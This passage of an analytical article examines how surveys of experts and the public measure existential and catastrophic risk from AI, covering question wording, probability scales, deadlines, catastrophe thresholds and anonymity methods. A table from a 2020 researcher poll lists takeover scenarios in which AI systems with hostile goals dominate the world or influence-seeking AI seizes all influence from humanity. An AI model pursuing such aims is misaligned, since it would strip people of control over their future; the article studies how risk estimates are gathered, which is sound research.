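| False or manipulative content | Misinformation, manipulation, slop, indistinguishability | 12.5% |
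| Advanced AI and loss of control | Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety, disempowerment | 12.0% |

Harmful or incorrect use comes first by a wide margin, and the other three are too close to rank. The merged categories are also debatable, because "safety" covers unspecified fears and "disempowerment" includes loss of meaning as machines take over work. Many people in the bottom row may therefore not have had extinction in mind. Even so, the low figure for existential risk is not evidence that worries about powerful AI are rare, because the researchers split those worries among at least five codes.

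### Threats that overlap

A list is also hard to interpret if one disaster fits under two items. The 2008 Oxford questionnaire listed both "all wars" and "all nuclear wars", so a consistent respondent had to put the first at least as high as the second. Readers therefore cannot infer from the order of the two which weapons people fear.

AI is harder to categorize because it can contribute to other threats. Suppose a respondent sees a 2% chance of extinction from a pandemic without help from AI, a 2% chance from AI without a pandemic, and a 1% chance that terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills everyone. If the respondent counts the designed virus as a pandemic, pandemics rank above AI, 3% to 2%. Counting it as AI reverses the order. Counting it under both gives each category 3%, so the risks appear to total 6% when the total is 5%.

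Unless the questionnaire gives a rule for classifying disasters, respondents will probably use different ones. A virus designed with AI would count as a pandemic if disasters are classified by what kills people, but as an AI disaster if they are classified by what made them possible. The first rule suits a health ministry planning its vaccine stocks, and the second suits someone deciding whether to regulate AI. Respondents with the same beliefs can rank the threats in opposite orders if they use different rules.

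### A list meant to cover every case

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett tried to avoid these problems in their August 2020 poll of AI safety and governance researchers on how an AI catastrophe would come about. They offered five scenarios, plus "other scenarios", and several of the definitions excluded cases that belonged under another option.

| Scenario | What happens | Cases excluded |
|---|---|---|
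| Superintelligence | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | – |
| Influence-seeking AI | Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, take it all from humanity | – |
| Easily measured goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure, and humanity permanently loses some influence | Cases where either scenario above also occurs |
| War | AI makes a war between humans worse, and the war causes the catastrophe | Catastrophes that would have happened without AI |
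| Misuse | People deliberately use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe | Misuse in a war that AI developments brought about |
| Other scenarios | Anything else | – |

The five named scenarios had medians between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" had 20%. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* named no particular scenario as the winner and called it surprising that war and misuse did not rank above more speculative scenarios such as superintelligence.

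The tie depends on how Clarke, Carlier and Schuett divided the scenarios. The first three all involve AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total. As a single item, they would very likely have come first by a wide margin. Equal shares for all six items would also have given these three 50%, so listing them separately may have raised their total. In the simple model with k = 0.4, merging them into one item on a list of four would reduce their share from 50% to 40%, still well ahead of war or misuse.

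The medians were similar, but respondents disagreed strongly and did not simply divide 100% by six. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. Astral Codex Ten also reports that people tended to be somewhat more concerned about scenarios close to their own work. Those in policy, for instance, gave more weight to war and misuse, so inviting more of them would have changed the order slightly.

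Most respondents (69%) said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Support theory predicts this kind of drop, like the one in the doctors' probability for gastroenteritis when they saw more diagnoses. The researchers may also have been responding sensibly to good arguments for the new scenarios. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers encountered the arguments and the longer list at the same time.

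Respondents probably assign too little probability to an "other" option, which covers threats the organiser has missed. The Stanford doctors gave "none of the above" 50%, but if the longer list reflects their considered view, they should have given it closer to 69%. By the same reasoning, the 20% for "other scenarios" may be too low, even though it was the highest median in the survey. Some respondents described what they had in mind, and most of those scenarios had never appeared in print. A later survey could list the most common ones, though each new item would reduce the shares of the existing five.

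## Asking for probabilities: scale, time horizon and definition of catastrophe

Probabilities show whether one threat is slightly more likely than another or a hundred times more likely, which a ranked list does not. But an organiser who asks for them has to choose the scale on which people answer, the date by which the disaster must happen and how many deaths count as a disaster. In one pair of surveys, changing the scale and adding a few examples of rare events cut the estimates by a factor of more than half a million.

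### Percentages and "1 in X"

Those two surveys accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people who had predicted very accurately in earlier short-range tournaments) estimated the danger from AI, nuclear weapons and other threats, and tried to persuade one another. For comparison, the researchers also surveyed 912 college graduates, most of them from Britain and the United States, and asked them for percentages.

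In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten events with their probabilities, such as getting tails in a coin toss (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
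| Human extinction from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With about 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270.

The estimated risk from AI relative to all causes changed far less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered "1 in X". This suggests that a ranking of threats could stay the same even when a change of scale makes the probabilities useless. But these figures compare AI only with the total, so they don't show whether nuclear war, pandemics and AI would keep their order.

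The team changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which change lowered the answers. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about this. One thought the examples probably mattered more. Another expected the scale to matter even with few examples, because people usually see odds for lotteries and percentages for elections. A commenter proposed showing one group rare events as percentages and another group common events, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6), as odds. Adding groups that see rare events as odds and common events as percentages would separate the two effects completely.

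Showing respondents earlier estimates can also pull their answers upwards. The background notes for the XPT's question on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%. The AI experts' final median for extinction by 2100 was 3%.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people using a "1 in X" scale may take a larger X for a larger risk, and so think that 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. A worried respondent who makes this mistake will write a huge number and so report a tiny risk. Percentages are awkward below 1% because they need decimals. A survey could show respondents their answer in the other form ("1 in 15 million is 0.0000067%") and let them correct it.

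### Four answers from the same public

The college graduates also estimated the year in which humanity will die out and how many people will be born from 2023 onwards. Their median answers were the year 2500 and 9 billion births, according to Williams, who reported the results with the institute.

These answers are easier to compare after converting each into a date by which extinction is as likely as not. If p is the probability of extinction within the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, and the yearly risk never changes, then

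years until extinction is as likely as not = 78 × ln 2 / −ln(1 − p)

For the births, the conversion assumes that about 130 million people continue to be born each year, as now.

| What people estimated | Median answer | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Number of future births | 9 billion | about 2090 |
| Year of extinction | 2500 | 2500 |
| Probability by 2100, as a percentage | 5% | about 3080 |
| Probability by 2100, as "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | about 800 million years from now |

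The "1 in X" answer is very far from all the others. That is some reason to distrust it, because the birth and date questions produced gloomy answers even though they offered no percentage scale. But those answers may not reflect careful estimates either. A commenter on Williams's post suggested that people imagined an extinction scenario and wrote down its year without considering how likely it was. Most of these respondents probably had no stable estimate that any question could have elicited.

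The XPT's participants were more consistent than the public. The experts put extinction by 2100 at 6%, the year of extinction at 6261 and future births at 135 billion, which convert by the same methods to roughly 900, 4,200 and 1,000 years left for humanity. The superforecasters' answers (1%, the year 15,000 and 500 billion births) convert to about 5,400, 13,000 and 3,800 years. In each group, the longest figure is at most five times the shortest, compared with about 15 times for the public even when the "1 in X" answer is excluded. Some of the remaining gap may be deliberate, because a person who expects a dangerous century followed by safer ones should give a later date than a constant risk implies.

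### Whether AI researchers would react the same way

The ESPAI respondents answered in percentages, so a similar effect could undermine the best-known figure on what AI researchers believe. Grace and colleagues concede in their paper that the effect might apply to their respondents at some scale, though they think expertise and mathematical training might reduce it. In AI Impacts' FAQ of October 2025, Grace gives several reasons for doubting that it matters much.

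Grace argues that someone who believes in a 0.0001% chance and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Grace also points out that many respondents gave answers well above 5%. If 5% were a clumsy way of writing a tiny number, it would be unclear what 10% and 50% meant.

These are good arguments against rounding as the cause, but they are weaker if respondents have no number in mind and look for one that sounds right. A person who thinks extinction is "unlikely but worth worrying about" might pick 5% on a scale from 0 to 100, but 1 in 100,000 after reading the odds of being struck by lightning.

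Grace also argues that people who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines should have come across other rare events, and would have lowered their estimates if such comparisons had a lasting effect. Their estimates are instead similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents. The argument is weaker because these people chose to think about the subject, and many of them have probably also read earlier surveys in which the answer was 5%.

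An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, also expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so practised forecasters can give tiny numbers on a percentage scale. A critic replied that an effect of six orders of magnitude could shrink a lot and still be important. If the experts' 3% fell by a factor of 10,000, it would be about 1 in 330,000.

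Grace wrote that, to her knowledge, researchers had observed the effect only once. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with AI researchers. AI Impacts is well placed to run one, because it already assigns different versions of its questions at random. Grace notes that even if the researchers' answers did fall, it would still be unclear which set was more reliable.

### Three versions of the extinction question

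In the 2023 ESPAI, each respondent received one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Answers to all three were percentages.

| Cause in the question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | none | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | none | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
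| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Terrorists using AI to make a virus would be another. The gap between the means is probably real, since chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one survey in a hundred. Grace and colleagues also found medians of 5% and 10% for these two versions of the question in 2022.

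One explanation, from support theory, is that the second version describes a particular way for things to go wrong, which makes the disaster easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have misread it as the chance of extinction if humans cannot control AI. Conjecture's staff, who answered both questions in similar wording, did rate the risk from loss of control below the risk from AI in general. Seeing the two questions together may have helped them be consistent.

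The medians exaggerate the difference. The second median is double the first, but the second mean is only a fifth higher. People tend to answer in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%, and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

The 100-year limit made little difference. The median stayed at 5%, and the drop in the mean from 16.2% to 14.4% could be due to chance. Most respondents may believe that the danger will come within a century or not at all, or they may have paid little attention to the limit. AI Impacts concludes only that the median researcher puts the risk over all time at 5% or more, since a risk cannot shrink when the period gets longer.

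The mean answer to ESPAI's question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes was only 9%, well below the means for all three extinction questions, while the median was again 5%. The answers should have been higher, because the category is broader than extinction and disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that machines would outperform people at every task.

The most likely reason is that respondents had to divide 100% among several outcomes, from good to bad, so they could raise the probability of one only by lowering that of others. People judging a single outcome, like the doctors in Tel Aviv, don't have this constraint. Question order may also have contributed, because the extinction questions came at the end of the survey, after some respondents had read about other dangers from AI.

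Grace acknowledges that none of these questions can be used to determine how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments, and in Grace's experience AI researchers often worry more about those than about extinction. The results therefore don't support a headline saying that researchers see a 5% chance of AI killing everyone.

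### A 69-year gap between two similar questions

ESPAI also asked one group of respondents to estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group to estimate when machines will be able to do the same for every *occupation*. Both groups had to consider only whether this would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

| Question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
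|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation consists mostly of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The forecast dates for these two milestones should therefore be close together, but they were more than 60 years apart in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

Grace and colleagues don't know why people asked about occupations expected full automation later than people asked about tasks. Only the tasks group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, then had to name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult cases may have made full automation seem further away. They may also have pictured more physical work when they read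 "occupation", or estimated when employers would actually replace people, despite being instructed not to.

The question format also affected the forecasts. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. They gave the other half fixed time spans, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probability by the end of each. For machines that can do every task, the 50% date was 17 years away under the first method and 34 years away under the second. The published date of 2047 gives both methods equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

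These dates affect how a reader should interpret an extinction estimate with a deadline. A researcher who expects machines to take over all work in 2047 has to consider half a century of possible disasters before 2100. One who expects this in 2116 might give a very low probability of extinction by 2100 and still think such machines would be extremely dangerous.

### How the deadline changes the order

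XPT participants estimated risks by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for the superforecasters:

| Disaster and cause | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction: AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction: nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
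| Extinction: causes not due to humans | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Catastrophe: AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe: nuclear weapons | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Catastrophe: causes not due to humans | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% |

With a 2030 deadline, AI is the least likely of the three causes of extinction, one-tenth as likely as nuclear weapons. With a 2050 deadline, it is the most likely, at three times the probability for nuclear weapons, and by 2100 it is five times as likely as they are. An organiser could therefore put AI at the top or the bottom of this list by changing only the deadline. The level of harm also matters, as in the 2008 Oxford survey, because nuclear weapons remain the most likely cause of a catastrophe at all three dates.

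Dividing the increases by the number of years gives a rough picture of how the superforecasters saw the two risks of catastrophe.

| Period | Nuclear weapons, risk per year | AI, risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 0.06% | 0.001% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.04% | 0.03% |

The superforecasters' estimate of nuclear risk was fairly steady, as one would expect for weapons that already exist. Their estimate of AI risk was close to zero at first, then rose to more than half the nuclear risk. A question with a short deadline covers only the years before they expected AI to become dangerous.

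They were probably wrong about how long that would take. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which reviewed the predictions that could be checked by then, found that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a probability of only 2.3%. If the same people answered today, AI might overtake nuclear weapons at an earlier date in their forecasts.

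The institute also reports that superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1% when they had to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. This comparison is doubtful because the first figure covers extinction caused by AI, while the second question, as the institute quotes it, covers human extinction without naming a cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1% without the assumption, so much of the apparent increase could come from the difference in wording.

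A later project shows how a deadline can exaggerate a disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week discussion in 2023 between 11 people who considered the risk low and 11 who considered it high. At the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. The medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group, for the chance that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years.

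The second question has both a longer deadline and a broader list of bad outcomes, so their effects cannot be separated. At a constant rate, the sceptics' 0.12% risk by 2100 would grow to only about 1.5% over a thousand years, well below their 30% answer. They must have expected the risk to rise after 2100, or put most of the 30% on outcomes less severe than an existential catastrophe. The two groups' timelines for AI are evidence for the first explanation. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, but the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the median worried participant.

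### How much harm counts as a catastrophe

Two expert studies of AI risk published in 2026 seem to contradict each other. Saeri and colleagues report that, if nobody takes further action, 18 of their 24 AI risks each have a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that began in 2025, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 much lower, at 1% if AI progresses rapidly and 0.08% if it progresses slowly (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

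Different definitions of catastrophe explain much of this. LEAP and the XPT both set the threshold at the death of more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. Saeri and colleagues required only a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and according to the University of Queensland (2026), they also counted a worldwide collapse of democracy and civil rights.

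The financial threshold is low for a catastrophe. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2025. At that rate, reported losses would pass $100 billion in five years, without counting crimes reported elsewhere or not at all. Not all of this crime involves AI, and it is unclear whether the experts added up losses from separate incidents. But an expert who did could count ongoing AI-assisted fraud as a catastrophe.

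Another LEAP question used a threshold closer to that of Saeri and colleagues, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The public's estimate was the lowest here, although in the XPT surveys the public had given extinction a higher probability than the superforecasters had.

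If such an event does happen, the LEAP experts gave a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying 62% by a quarter gives roughly a 16% chance by that date. This is still hard to reconcile with the other study. If Saeri and colleagues' 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

The risks are not independent, since the same disaster could fall under several of them, so the true combined figure should be lower. Even so, the LEAP experts gave a low probability to an event with a far lower death threshold. Besides the choice of experts, the most likely reasons for the difference are that Saeri and colleagues divided AI risk into 24 items, and that LEAP's experts had to picture a single event instead of losses that build up over time.

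### Slow and rapid AI progress

The LEAP survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, also measured how much the experts' estimates of the risk depend on the speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The table compares the experts' median probabilities of an AI catastrophe with those of the XPT's AI experts, who did not have to assume either scenario.

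| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The Forecasting Research Institute says that rapid progress raises the estimated risk roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some experts thought that smaller disasters would serve as warnings and lead to safeguards before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

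The XPT experts' 12% is higher than the LEAP experts' estimate even under rapid progress. This is surprising because AI advanced faster after 2022 than XPT participants had predicted. The choice of experts is a plausible reason. About 42% of the XPT's experts across all fields had attended an effective altruism meeting, according to a passage from the report quoted in a comment on the institute's announcement.

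LEAP's experts also estimated the probability of a catastrophe from any cause, including AI. Under rapid progress, the median estimates by 2100 were 15% for any cause and 10% for AI. To calculate AI's share of the risk, the institute divided each expert's AI estimate by the same expert's total and took the median of the results, which is more reliable than dividing one median by the other. AI's share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

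If AI accounts for 67% of the total risk, it outranks all other causes combined, but at 30%, nuclear war or pandemics could rank above it. Experts who rank AI first may therefore do so as much because of how fast they expect the technology to advance as because of how dangerous they think it is.

A reader who wants a single probability has to decide how likely each scenario is. If w is the chance of rapid progress, and the only alternative is slow progress, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is

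P = 10% × w + 2% × (1 − w) = 2% + 8% × w

This gives 4% if the chance of rapid progress is 25%, and 8% if it is 75%. LEAP's published scenario probabilities are not an ideal source for w, because they come from a question about which scenario the panel's members will later choose as the best match.

The experts also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Those who attributed a large share of the total risk to AI argued that it is becoming part of every route to disaster, so a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Others treated threats such as nuclear war as separate dangers that would exist without AI.

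## Anonymity and what people are willing to say

People who expect AI to destroy humanity may hesitate to say so in a survey, and so may people who think the idea is absurd. In the August 2020 poll of AI safety and governance researchers, one respondent gave probabilities of 65% where they expected many respected colleagues to say 10%. The respondent later wrote that they had felt uneasy because such numbers might make them or their community seem a bit weird. They gave their real estimates anyway, and believed the survey was anonymous.

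Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that other people will approve of. Organisers usually try to reduce it by promising anonymity, but they use the word for several different arrangements.

### Who can connect an answer to a person

| Arrangement | Who can connect an answer to a person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Nobody | Harvard poll, 2026 |
| Confidential | Only the researchers | ESPAI |
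| Pseudonymous | Nobody for certain, but other participants see a username | Estimates that forum members post under a username |
| Named | Everyone | Toby Ord's estimate of one in six |

Kestin and Soares polled the audience at a Harvard talk through a QR code and collected no personal information. They could still match 89 people's answers from before and after the talk, so the polling system must have linked each person's responses without using names. An organiser can therefore track changes of opinion in an anonymous survey.

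ESPAI is confidential but not anonymous. AI Impacts wrote to named authors, paid them and later compared those who replied with those who did not, but it published the data without names. Bensinger also removed respondents' names from the 2021 survey before publishing the answers. Removing names protects people less than it seems to in a small field, since respondents may care more about what the person running the survey thinks of them than about what the public thinks.

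*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Answers were anonymous by default, but respondents could identify themselves at the end, which allowed the team to audit the results and ask follow-up questions.

A username protects people mainly from outsiders, such as an employer, and less from embarrassment in front of a group they meet repeatedly. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the XPT's organisers, explains that participants made their first forecasts before seeing anyone else's, then shared forecasts and reasons in teams. Someone who has defended an estimate of 20% to the same teammates for weeks has a reputation to protect, even under a username.

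Named estimates usually come from individuals who decide to publish them. Similarly, people chose whether to sign the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They gave no probabilities. The list omits people who disagreed and people who agreed but did not want to be seen signing, so nobody can use it to calculate what share of AI researchers holds that view.

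### Pressures in opposite directions

People may lower their stated estimates because they fear looking foolish or alarmist. Bensinger suggested that people sound like sober scientists when they call a risk unlikely but worth attention, and like doomsday cranks when they call it likely. People with high estimates may also worry about starting a panic or being accused of it, and may not want to spend time defending an unusual view.

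This can happen without any intention to mislead. The respondent who felt uneasy in 2020 also described two conversations with people who seemed likely to be put off by high probabilities. Afterwards, the respondent noticed having given uncharacteristically low chances of very powerful AI arriving within ten years. If people adjust their estimates unconsciously, a promise of anonymity may not fully undo the effect.

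Fear of embarrassment can also stop people from answering at all. Karger says staff at US intelligence agencies had little incentive to take part in forecasting projects, because a bad forecast might embarrass them and people might forget a good one.

Loyalty to an employer can push estimates down or up. A developer who thinks the company's products may kill everyone has to justify working there, at least to themselves. An employee of an AI safety charity who puts the risk at 0.1% weakens the case for funding the charity.

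The evidence for this effect is thin. Michael and colleagues found that 82% of university researchers thought private firms had too much influence on the field, but only 58% of industry researchers agreed. Since the survey was anonymous, industry researchers' fear of their employers does not easily explain the gap. They may see their employers differently.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found only small differences between the forecasts of industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists in the first three rounds of LEAP. But those rounds mostly covered AI progress and use, and employees have less reason to be guarded about such forecasts than about the chance that their company will cause a disaster.

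People who want to fit in can give higher estimates in a community that expects high numbers. Bensinger acknowledged that knowing he considered the risk from AI high may have influenced some respondents. According to a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, high-status members of the community had written some of the 2026 summit's memos on AI-enabled seizures of power. A junior attendee who thought this danger was minor would have had a reason to keep quiet.

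Suppose two people privately put the risk from AI at 10%. One works at a university and writes 5% for fear of ridicule, while the other works in AI safety and writes 20% to fit in. Effective anonymity would raise the first answer and lower the second. In a sample with equal numbers of both, anonymity might barely move the median, even though every answer had been wrong by a factor of two.

These pressures can also change how threats rank in a survey, because people risk ridicule for worrying about some threats but not others, such as nuclear war. If respondents privately put extinction from AI at 4% and from nuclear war at 3%, but report only 2% for AI, nuclear war will rank first.

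### Experiments on sensitive questions

Most research on sensitive questions concerns topics such as drug use, prejudice and voting. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) combined 30 years of experiments that compared direct questions with a method that hides each person's answer. Results from the two methods typically differed by less than ten percentage points, and in some subject areas the difference was close to zero. An effect of that size could easily reverse the ranking of two threats with similar scores, but it would not make a widely held view appear rare.

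Researchers can seldom check survey answers against the truth. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion measure and compared the answers with the official result. Direct questions significantly underestimated the vote against the measure, while methods that hid individual answers came much closer. About 58% of voters had opposed the measure, so people may conceal even a majority opinion.

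Anonymity can also make answers worse. *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues, 2012) reports three experiments with college students. Complete anonymity sometimes led students to admit more embarrassing things, but it consistently made their answers less accurate, and they took less care. More extreme risk estimates in an anonymous survey are therefore not necessarily more honest.

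These findings are hard to apply to existential risk. A researcher can compare reported votes with an election result, but there is no record to check a reported estimate of extinction risk against, and many respondents have no settled estimate to hide. The studies also mostly concern admissions that nearly everyone would find embarrassing, whereas a high estimate of AI risk may be embarrassing in one department and expected in another.

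No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to rank existential threats with or without their names attached. AI Impacts could run one as part of ESPAI. Splitting 2,778 respondents into two equal groups would give it about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of just over five percentage points in the share who give AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction.

The main difficulty is that some people would refuse to answer under their own names, so the named and anonymous groups would no longer be comparable. AI Impacts could avoid this by inviting only people who agree in advance to be named, then telling a random half that their answers will be anonymous. This would leave out the people most afraid of being named, and anonymity might have a larger effect on them.

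### Hiding an answer even from the researcher

Two techniques let researchers estimate how many people hold a view without learning whether any particular person holds it.

In a list experiment, respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with, not which ones. Half of them, chosen at random, might see four harmless statements, such as "I learned to program before the age of 12". The other half would see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "AI will probably cause human extinction". If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 20% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

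*Hidden Topics* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind this calculation. Adding the sensitive statement must not change people's answers to the others, and respondents must report their totals truthfully. The choice of harmless statements matters too, because anyone who agrees with all five reveals that they agree with the sensitive one.

The other technique is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. In a later version called forced response, each person secretly rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question. Those who roll a 1 must say yes, those who roll a 6 must say no, and the rest tell the truth. If π is the share who really hold the view, the expected share of yes answers is

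P(yes) = 1/6 + (2/3)π

If 30% say yes, then

π = (0.30 − 1/6) / (2/3) = 20%

The protection is incomplete. In this example, 56% of the people who say yes hold the view, compared with 5% of those who say no, so a yes still raises suspicion but doesn't prove that the respondent holds the view.

The method also depends on people following instructions that may feel like lying. If half of those who roll a 1 but do not hold the view refuse to say yes, the share of yes answers falls from 30% to about 23%, and the estimate falls from 20% to 10%. In an online survey, respondents need to roll their own die, or they may suspect that the website can see the result.

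*Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2005) examined six studies that had checked individual answers against the truth. On average, 38% of answers were still wrong with randomised response, compared with 49% with other methods.

Both techniques add random noise, so they need more respondents than a direct question. The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error when 20% of people hold a view, for samples the size of Bensinger's survey and of ESPAI. The list experiment figures are based on an assumed standard deviation of 1 for the number of statements people agree with.

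| Method | 44 respondents | 2,778 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±12 points | ±1.5 points |
| Randomised response with a die | ±20 points | ±2.6 points |
| List experiment | ±59 points | ±7.4 points |

Randomised response needs about 300 respondents, and a list experiment about 2,500, to match the precision of a direct question put to 100 people. A list experiment would be too imprecise to be useful in a small poll of specialists, and even in a survey as large as ESPAI, its margin of error is about as large as the bias it is meant to remove. Randomised response is more practical, but an organiser would have to ask about each threat separately and turn each probability into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the chance of extinction is at least 10%.

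No published survey appears to have used either technique to ask people about existential risk. *Hidden Topics* applies list experiments to AI language models. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, so sample size is not a problem, but the results are not evidence of what AI researchers believe.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

People hide opinions they expect their colleagues to reject. If they are wrong about their colleagues, many of them may be hiding the same opinion from one another.

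To test how well researchers know their own field, Michael and colleagues asked them whether they agreed with various statements and how many of their peers they thought would agree. The results cover 327 people who said they had written at least two papers for leading conferences or journals in the field within three years, about 5% of all such authors.

| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
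|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) | 88% | 65% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 25% | 47% |
| AI trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
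| Releasing a system that is easy to misuse is unethical | 59% | 57% |

Confidence was no guide to accuracy. People who were "completely confident" in their predictions made the largest errors, about 21 percentage points on average.

Some of the apparent ignorance comes from the way people guess. Respondents chose among five ranges, and an unsure person would probably pick the middle one, 40% to 60%. Michael and colleagues note that this caution could explain part of the mismatch. Across the six statements in the table, the average predictions miss by a mean of 18 points, while answering 50% every time would miss by 23. The predictions in the last two rows look impressive mostly because the true figures were close to 50%.

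The survey offers little evidence that researchers hide their concerns about AI from one another. Of the respondents, 58% agreed that artificial general intelligence should be an important concern for the field, and their predictions of their peers' answers were similarly close to an even split. Roughly as predicted, 57% thought recent work was a significant step towards it.

Michael and colleagues also asked whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. Some respondents complained that the comparison was too extreme and said they would have agreed with a milder statement.

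Even when they are anonymous, people may answer partly to signal their views. Michael and colleagues suggest reading survey answers as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior", since people may agree with a statement because they associate it with their side in a familiar debate.

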